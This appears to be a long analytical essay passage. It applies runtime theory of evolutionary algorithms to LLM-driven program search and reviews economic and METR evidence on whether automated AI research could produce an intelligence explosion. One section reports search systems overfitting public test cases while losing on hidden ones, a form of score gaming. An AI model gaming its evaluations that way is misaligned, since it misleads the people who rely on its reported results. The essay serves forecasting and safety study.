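Unlike the (1+1) EA's mutations, a language model's proposals depend on its training, the problem statement and the programs in its prompt. Kötzing's form of the level sum allows this dependence, and it also allows a system to change its settings during the run. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of changing settings from the theory of self-adjusting evolutionary algorithms. Its system requests more candidates per call after three rounds that add nothing to an island's archive, and fewer after three successful rounds in a row.

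He and Zhou's more precise method requires the probabilities of moving between states to stay constant. If a state is just the current program, language-model search breaks this condition, because the same program can appear in different prompts. Including the whole archive and all the settings in the state could restore the condition, as long as the model stays fixed. But an archive that keeps growing never returns to an earlier state, so there would be too many probabilities to estimate.

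The assumptions behind the proven speed limits fit these searches less well. The n log n bound and the limit on parallel search cover only unary unbiased algorithms, which choose the places to change at random. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected 121 runs from four program-search systems and used a language model to classify every edit. Edits that changed a program's overall structure had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. The most frequent type of edit was tuning numerical settings. Prompts in these systems can also contain several earlier programs, which breaks the unary condition that each new candidate is made from only one earlier candidate.

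Even bounds for unrestricted algorithms assume that the algorithm gets information about the problem only from scores. Xu and colleagues' searches also use the problem statement and error messages. When Xu and colleagues reduced the feedback to a total score and a count of valid cases, the share of partly failing programs that independent refinement repaired at the next attempt fell from 52% to 36%. If the problem statement identifies the problem completely, the best possible algorithm could submit the answer on its first attempt, so the lower bound falls to one evaluation.

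Fitness-level lower bounds could still apply in principle. But they require an upper limit on the chance of improvement, and no one knows how to prove that a language model will not find the solution on its next attempt.

The upper bound also has a practical weakness, because programs with the same score can have very different chances of improvement. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In all nine, the first program it kept failed every public test. Later programs that also failed every test tied with it, and FlashEvolve, unlike the (1+1) EA, does not replace a program after a tie, so it kept returning to the same bad start. In one batch, none of its 198 programs for this problem was valid, while 46% of those from sequential refinement were. Since p_k must hold even for the worst program on a level, its correct value for this level would be close to zero.

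### Scores, goals and endpoints

For many mathematical problems, the evaluator can score a candidate exactly, but scores for coding agents are noisier. Zhang and colleagues first tested each agent on up to 60 SWE-bench tasks, then tested the most promising ones on 200. For an agent that solves 40% of such tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a typical error of about 6 percentage points with 60 tasks and about 3.5 with 200. By the rule for separating real gains from luck, confirming a 5-point gain takes about 100 tasks and a 2-point gain about 600. The runtime theorems on noise cover much simpler errors on bit strings.

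More tests do not help if they measure the wrong thing. ALE-Bench provides some test cases during the search and reserves others for the final score. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 sets of results on the hidden cases and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The search was elitist in the public score but not in the quality measured by the hidden cases, and a runtime bound would cover only the public score.

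Gains can also carry over to new tests. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although no Polyglot task had influenced its evolution.

The fixed-goal assumption usually holds within a single run, because the evaluator stays the same, but it often fails over a whole project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Each revision of those constraints and rewards can change which programs count as better. A level sum could bound the time of each run separately, but it would leave out the time people spend deciding what to ask for next.

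Most of these problems also have no known optimum. For packing 26 circles into a square, AdaEvolve reached a score of 2.636, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.635 and the best human result of 2.634. The small differences suggest that these scores are close to the maximum, but do not prove it. Neither the level sum nor drift analysis needs a known optimum. The level sum can use any target score as its top level, and drift analysis can measure distance to that target. But if the target is impossible to reach, the chance of improvement is zero on some level and the bound is infinite.

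### Whether gains flatten

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the typical run as "jackpot-then-flat". Their runs lasted 100 iterations, and the median run reached its final best after about 75 on mathematical problems and 49 on contest problems. In 100 independent draws, the best result is equally likely to come at any position, so it arrives at around 50 on average. A search that builds on its successes should keep improving for longer. The timing on the contest problems is therefore no evidence of cumulative progress, but the later timing on the mathematical problems suggests some.

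Much of the progress late in the searches on mathematics problems came from tuning numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only these settings, using Bayesian optimization. With 24 tests per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier.

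Xu and colleagues measured progress over a wider range of budgets on ten ALE-Bench problems:

| Tokens per problem | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashEvolve's score | 1,407 | 1,508 | 1,557 | 1,602 | 1,672 |

The gains per token shrink. The first extra 150,000 tokens add 101 points, but the next 300,000 add only 49. Each doubling of the budget still adds about 75 points on average, both below and above 600,000 tokens. If each 75 points counts as a level, every level takes about twice as many tokens as the one before, as in the earlier example where each improvement halves the share of better ideas. For progress to accelerate, the search would have to become more than twice as efficient at each level. A better contest program does not improve the search that produced it, so these curves measure rising difficulty without any feedback.

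The trend is based on three runs per problem, and another measure of quality could change the shape of the curve. The Darwin Gödel Machine does have feedback, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether its gains would continue beyond 80 steps.

### What a run would have to record

Published curves show how high a search climbed but rarely give the chance of improvement at each level. To estimate p_k, a researcher could divide the number of runs that left level k by the total number of tests that all runs spent there, including runs that never left. The records would need to contain:

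- every candidate, including those that failed to run, and every model call that produced no candidate;
- the best score before each test, and whether the candidate beat it;
- the parent program, prompt, model and settings, so that others can repeat the attempt;
- the tokens and time spent;
- the version of the search system, if it can modify itself.

Much of this information already exists. Pelleriti and colleagues published programs, prompts, scores and parent links from their runs, and Xu and colleagues recorded the token count at which each program arrived. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* shows that AlphaEvolve saves the scores of each completed program.

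The data mainly lack repeated trials, because a single run leaves each level at most once. Pelleriti and colleagues came closest to measuring p_k. They took 36 prompts that had produced a new best score and repeated each one ten times. The new programs almost always ran, and their median score was 76% of the original. This shows that part of the gain was reproducible, but not how often a repeat would beat the previous best. The experiment also covered only prompts that had already succeeded, which probably have better odds than most. Ten repeats per prompt are too few, because if the true chance of beating the previous best is 5%, all ten fail 60% of the time.

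Estimating a 1% chance to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10,000 tests. These would cost about 700 dollars at the per-test cost of Xu and colleagues' independent refinement. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks for 80 steps, so 10,000 steps would take nearly five years at the same pace.

The average chance of improvement on a level can also be a poor guide to how long the search will wait there. Suppose half the programs on a level have a 10% chance of improvement and half have a 0.1% chance, and the search stays with whichever program it has. If every program had the average chance of about 5%, the average wait would be about 20 tests, but here it is 505. A level where the search has stalled is even harder to assess. After 100 failures in a row at a constant chance of success, a researcher can be 95% confident that the chance is below about 3%, but the upper bound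 on runtime requires a minimum chance above zero, which can't be established from failures alone.

Researchers could check whether a system has become better at improving itself by giving early and late versions of it the same starting program, test and budget, and comparing how often each finds an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already contains the agents needed for this experiment.

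## What do measurements of AI research say about the returns?

Outsiders cannot see how many experiments researchers run at each level of ability across AI research as a whole, or how many succeed, so economists compare the growth of total research effort with the improvement in software. They summarize the result as r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative effort. Progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

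The ratio combines several quantities that are separate in the level sum. A low r could mean that the chance of improvement p_k falls quickly, that each test requires more resources, or that researchers duplicate each other's work. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their uncertainty ranges include 1.

### Counting doublings

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report, which defined r, relies mainly on image recognition data. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers in the field and estimated an r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar comparisons gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic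 problems.

Eth and Davidson think the image recognition figure is too low for AI software as a whole. It leaves out both new capabilities and the improvements that developers make after the main training run. Counting either one might double r, so their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, because researchers would then have no additional computing power for experiments.

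Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this reasoning into a single number in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the image recognition estimate and adjusted it five times:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable (times 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining (times 1.45) | 4 |
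| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new hardware scales (times 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct estimate of r, and the final estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. For the second row, small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, the final estimate would be 1.02 with the lower factor and 1.5 with the higher one.

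Davidson and Houlden then set a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median to three times it. They spread the probability evenly over this range on a log scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1. Their claim that progress would probably accelerate therefore depends on a range they chose by judgment.

In their simulations, the starting speed often matters more than r. They assume that software currently doubles every three months and that fully automating AI research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median speedup, the first doubling takes 11 days. With r at 1.2 and their median allowance for duplication and fixed computing power, the next doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first. In about 60% of their simulations, AI makes more than three years of progress at recent rates within one year, and in about 20%, it makes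 more than ten.

In these simulations, r also declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. With their middle estimate of the distance to those limits, r would fall from 1.2 to 1 after efficiency had risen about seventyfold. Progress would then start to slow, although most of the possible improvement would remain.

The estimates of r describe how the effort per improvement changes. The initial speed-up concerns how fast the loop runs, which training time could limit. Forethought's earlier report suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still produce a model with ten times as much effective training.

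### The case for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 piece for Epoch AI that neither the data nor the growth model can settle the question. They estimated r at 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21), measuring research effort by the number of published papers. But a count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection inspired by work in computer vision.

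Another estimate measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency grew threefold. This gives an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from papers. The figure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

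Neither figure is adjusted for fixed hardware. In their simplest model, r falls to a third of its previous value if computing power supplies two-thirds of the growth in research effort and then stops growing. That would lower the central estimates from 1.89 to 0.63 and from 0.96 to 0.32, and both would then imply that progress slows down.

Ho and Whitfill also object to extrapolating the growth equation this far. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how much research can happen at once. The equation therefore implies that a sudden enough increase in AI researchers would produce almost unlimited progress in minutes, even though their experiments would still take time to run.

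They propose experiments to test the assumptions separately. Randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers would show how much the budget affects the number of improvements they find. Other experiments could measure how often a method that works in a small training run also works in a large one, and how much past progress came from better data. Random budgets would come closest to measuring p_k separately from the resources a test requires. Only a few companies could afford tests at full scale.

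### Can more thinking replace computing power?

The loss of two-thirds of r depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing computing power, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output.

Suppose the two inputs start with equal weight, and AI increases research labor a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. In the standard formula, research effort rises about 330-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, 32-fold if it is 1, just under twofold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is 0.

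Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research staff from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes.

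They then changed the unit from raw computing power to near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs comparable in size to the largest models of the time. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the price of one calculation fell relative to wages, while frontier models grew so much larger that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. More efficient algorithms do not increase the number of such experiments, because they benefit the frontier model and the test run equally.

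If the elasticity is below 1, their model allows an explosion only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. If it is above 1, an explosion requires r to be greater than 1, as before.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always one-third of training computing. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

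In the level sum, better thinking can raise p_k, while computing power determines how many tests fit into a month. Every level still takes at least one test, so a laboratory would have to make its tests smaller to get around a shortage of computing power. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If such predictions were always reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand small tests with the computing power needed for one large one. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. By the same reasoning, the tests would have to keep shrinking relative to frontier models to change that condition.

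### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, replaces the single condition on r with two. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it has already automated. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion happens only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability each exceed 1.

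Efficiency alone fails because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI does 90% of the tasks and none can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labor can raise research output to at most ten times what people could do alone. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about substitution between tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Capability alone also fails, because the same number of AI researchers would have to cover more and more tasks.

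Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, he combines four published estimates. He gives half the weight to the first because it measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The last column below shows the result of applying his formula to each estimate separately.

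| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5 times | 1.07 |

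The fourth estimate is so low because most of the efficiency gains it covers depended on models becoming larger. Together, these gains improved efficiency by a factor of 6,930 from 2012 to 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If future gains also depend on growing hardware, they could largely disappear in a software-only explosion. The same concern led Davidson and Houlden to reduce their estimate from 3 to 1.7.

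The 95% interval for the efficiency returns is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52. If the first 10% gain in software takes a week, a thousandfold gain takes about 18 weeks at the top of the interval, 58 weeks at the central estimate and 680 years at the bottom. These times assume that efficiency is the only constraint, that the returns stay constant and that researchers do not duplicate work.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then estimates how much research work consists of longer tasks. By his baseline figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people.

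This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The sample is small, because only 15 of the tasks used to estimate the distribution took people more than four hours. If the estimate includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. The median capability returns were only 2.01, mainly because the ranges for substitution and task length extend further below his baseline values than above them. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of simulations, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

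The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all the other inputs exactly would resolve 24% of it. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Efficiency determines how much AI labor a laboratory can put into each search, and capability determines how much of the loop still has to wait for people. Neither directly measures the chance that a proposed change succeeds. The model accounts for that chance only by assuming that improvements become harder to find. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it cannot show whether that need would stop an explosion. Tadepalli lists this among the model's main limitations, along with its omission of AI whose research judgment is better than that of the best people.

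### Feedback through the rest of the economy

A software loop with r below 1 could still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, models innovation as a network in which advances in one sector help research in others. AI is one sector in this economy-wide loop. The model also accounts for how quickly AI takes over tasks.

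A simpler calculation, which is not theirs, shows why the links matter. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency times the amount of hardware, and fixed shares of them work on improving each. If each doubling of cumulative research doubles software efficiency 0.8 times and hardware 0.3 times, it doubles the number of AI researchers 1.1 times. Because this is more than one doubling, the combined loop accelerates, although neither software nor hardware would do so alone.

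Historical returns to hardware research have been much higher than 0.3. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, although these may be too high. A loop that includes hardware could therefore pass the threshold easily. But people or machines would have to build factories and chips, so each cycle could take longer than in a software loop. The network model is therefore mainly relevant to how fast the loop runs and which inputs can grow.

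### Faster progress at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test results, training, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

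Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

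This measures the speed of the loop but does not show whether r is above 1. Suppose efficiency had also begun to improve twice as fast. If research effort still grew 2.4-fold a year, Tadepalli's formula would give efficiency returns of about 2.1. But if AI caused most of the acceleration, it was adding to research effort, and the number of human researchers no longer measures the total. If total effort were growing 5.6-fold a year, the returns would still be 1.07.

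The missing number is the growth of human and AI research effort combined. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. It published only the combined shares, not the rating for each kind of task, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings to replace his estimate based on task length.

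A doubling of speed is also compatible with very different futures. Suppose the past year brought two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed stays the same, the next year will bring two more. If the speed instead doubles after every two years' worth of progress, as in Solomonoff's model, the next steps will take six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many of them will fit into a single year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. As Ord warned, measurements over a limited period cannot show whether the acceleration will compound.

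Evidence that improvements are not becoming much harder to find would support the faster extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. This is the part of the assessment most relevant to p_k, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

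Capabilities had also sped up near the start of the earlier period that METR used for comparison, apparently for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without AI speeding up research.

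Whether a measurement shows acceleration also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions. If AI research depends partly on skills that developers do not train directly, progress on well-defined tasks could overstate the acceleration of the whole loop.

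Companies already have to make decisions based on this uncertain evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

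### Pretraining loss and the cost of a test

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, but developers can measure pretraining loss over many generations of models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

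The loss curve measures what the research loop produces per month. It does not record how many ideas researchers tested, so a steeper fall could come from a higher chance of success, larger gains per success, cheaper tests or more computing power. Loss also misses everything models learn from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

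In his examples, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A forecaster who used loss to measure distance from the goal would have missed the progress between the Claude models and put the two OpenAI models in the wrong order.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If the frontier can advance without ever larger training runs, a laboratory with growing computing power can run more near-frontier experiments each year.

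It could also change the estimates of returns. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, and a higher share would raise his capability returns. If the share were 80%, for example, they would be about 6 instead of 3.45. That would make little difference to his conclusion, because efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations. Faster efficiency progress would matter much more, but Kaplan's account concerns growth in capability, not the falling cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so experiments still need it despite faster algorithmic progress.

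## Which arguments about an intelligence explosion do the theorems support or refute?

Since the measured returns are compatible with both acceleration and decline, many writers argue from general claims about intelligence, evolution or computation. Several of these claims are about how search works, so runtime theory can test them. The runtime papers do not discuss these arguments, so the comparisons below are inferences.

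### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument step by step. Its crucial premise is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence would have grown more than a hundredfold.

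The thesis does not determine how long this takes. If the first generation takes a month, all 49 take about ten months when each takes 10% less time than the last, and 88 years when each takes 10% more. Chalmers addresses timing with a separate premise, that the machines will run on much faster hardware than the human brain, but a single speedup would not make each generation take less time than the last.

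The thesis does affect how far progress can go. Chalmers considers a case where it fails, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however quickly the generations follow each other. He needs the thesis only over a limited range, such as 100 generations, so a proof that growth must eventually stop would not refute his argument.

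As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

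Fitness levels raise the same difficulty, because the bound p_k must hold for every candidate on level k. If equally intelligent systems differ greatly in design ability, intelligence is a poor way to define the levels. Chalmers's argument can avoid this, because he allows any self-amplifying ability, such as programming, to replace intelligence.

Good's argument also requires a way to keep earlier gains. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Harris calls this allocation the program's fitness and proves that it need not rise over time. In the simplest counterexample, each program has only one possible successor, which is less fit than its parent.

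Harris then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Under these assumptions, fitness converges to the highest value the programs can reach. An elitist search and a laboratory that stores its old models are similarly protected against losing their best results. But Harris's theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes, so it supports eventual improvement but not a fast takeoff.

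Chalmers also considers whether progress could get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve. He thinks this is less likely because intelligence can vary in so many ways. On Jump_3, however, every string at the edge of the gap is a local maximum, and doubling the number of bits makes the gap take eight times as long to cross. More dimensions help only if some of them lead around the gap.

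His other reply is "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a distant promising region and goes straight to it. This reply is stronger, because a bound on the (1+1) EA does not apply to a searcher that chooses its changes differently. Some algorithms solve a version of Jump in on the order of n log n evaluations by learning from strings inside the gap. But a designer can leap only with information about where to go, which a needle function does not provide.

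### Evolution as a weak optimizer

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that natural selection is slow and blind, so intelligent designers should outdo it. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, so it would have to arise about 17 times, on average, before it took hold. It would then take about 875 generations to spread. The (1+1) EA, by contrast, keeps every improvement it finds.

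Evolution also has to make many changes in a particular order. If gene B helps only organisms that already have gene A, selection cannot favor B until A is common. LeadingOnes has the same structure, and knowing the order of its bits makes a 100-bit search about 170 times as fast. Engineers can also reach designs that lack useful intermediate stages. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a few times.

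From this he infers that each improvement in intelligence should be easier for engineers than for evolution. Black-box complexity supports a limited version of the claim. The best method in a wider class never needs more evaluations than the best method in a narrower class, and on OneMax it needs far fewer. But engineers might not find that method, and they might not be able to run as many tests as evolution did.

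Engineers can have a large advantage over evolution and still slow down at the same rate. Suppose each improvement takes evolution twice as many tests as the one before, and engineers always need a thousandth as many tests as evolution. The engineers progress much faster, but each improvement still takes them twice as long as the last. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the difficulty curves for evolution and engineers could have different shapes, though he thinks an unfavorable irregularity is improbable without specific evidence for one.

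### Does self-improvement compound?

Yudkowsky bases his argument for acceleration on the fossil record, which shows that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution itself worked in much the same way throughout, so he concludes that brains did not become much harder to improve. He argues that progress should have accelerated if the improved minds had been doing the improving.

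The level sum supports this reasoning if its premises hold. If every level would take a fixed searcher equally long, a searcher that becomes 10% faster at each level finishes infinitely many levels in 11 times the time it spends on the first. But past waits do not guarantee that later ones will be similar. On Jump_3 with 100 bits, the step from 96 to 97 ones takes about 67 evaluations, and the next improvement takes 2.65 million. An observer could not predict this increase from the earlier scores.

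The argument also assumes that better minds are better at improving minds. Biology offers a partial test of this assumption, because natural selection also acts on mutation rates. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that these rates typically evolve to low values on rugged landscapes, which have many peaks. In evolutionary algorithms, self-adjusting mutation rates worked on simple problems but generally settled at poor values on more complex ones. Selection for immediate success can therefore make a search worse at finding later improvements. A laboratory could avoid this by judging AI systems by how well their descendants perform, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to do.

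Yudkowsky expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which self-improving systems either get stuck or improve explosively, and few make slow, steady progress. These outcomes are sharply divided only if capability can grow without limit. In the earlier growth example, systems with r = 0.8 and r = 1.25 both improved tenfold within a year.

### Evolution as evidence that search works

Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it much faster. Evolution's success shows that a search without foresight can produce intelligence, but it is weak evidence of how long such a search usually takes, because we could only have evolved on a planet where it succeeded.

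Yudkowsky illustrates this with people who have five hours to pick five locks. If each lock takes 10 to 100 hours on average, almost everyone fails. The few who succeed typically spend similar amounts of time on every lock, even if one is ten times as hard as another, so their times don't reveal how hard each lock was. He concludes that a very hard step could lie far back in evolution, but that the roughly 50 million years between mouse-like ancestors and humans are probably too short to contain one.

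He goes further and argues that even a step that took evolution 10¹⁰⁰ tries cannot be very hard in an absolute sense, because evolution is such a crude method. The needle function is a counterexample, since no method can find the needle among 10¹⁰⁰ candidates in fewer than about 5 × 10⁹⁹ tests on average. Yudkowsky's better reply is that engineers could study the brains that evolution has already made. The bound would then no longer apply, because it assumes a black box, where the searcher can learn about the answer only by testing candidates.

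*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long evolution needs to discover a new biological function. In its basic model, a DNA sequence of L letters gains the function when it matches a target sequence closely enough. Until then, all sequences are equally fit, so chance determines which mutations survive.

Suppose half the letters are wrong. A mutation hits a wrong letter half the time and corrects it a third of the time, so it brings the sequence closer to the target with probability 1/6. It spoils a correct letter with probability 1/2, so on average each mutation moves the sequence a third of a letter further away. The two effects balance only when three-quarters of the letters are wrong, as in a typical random sequence.

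Once a sequence of length L is closer to its target than a certain balance point, mutations move it away from the target more often than toward it. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if success requires getting closer than the balance point by a fixed fraction of L, the expected time grows exponentially with L. A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. The chance that a random sequence of that length matches a target in at least half its positions is about one in 10⁶⁴, while bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations.

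Chatterjee and colleagues show that if one search takes exponential time, a polynomial number of independent searches starting far from the target will almost certainly still all fail in polynomial time. For example, if one AI agent had a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of success, a million independent agents would together have about a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance.

One proposed explanation for evolution's success is that it often starts close to an answer. Gene duplication can repeatedly produce sequences that are only a few mutations from a useful new function. If a sequence has 1,000 letters and two are wrong, the chance that the next two mutations fix both is (2/3,000) · (1/3,000), or 1 in 4.5 million. Most attempts drift away, but with enough fresh starts one succeeds. The number of attempts needed grows as a power of the sequence length L, much as the wait on Jump_k grows as a power of n. AI developers also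 start many experiments from systems that already work, and by this analogy they would do well as long as each new ability is only a few changes away from an existing system.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) calls the arguments of Chatterjee et al. trivial and perhaps tautological. The criticism is partly right about their basic model, since a search without guidance is bound to be slow, but they also extend their result to one kind of landscape with a gradient. The model is still relevant to the argument from biology, because "Evolution did it, so search can" omits what made evolution's search feasible, such as guidance along the way or a supply of nearby starting points.

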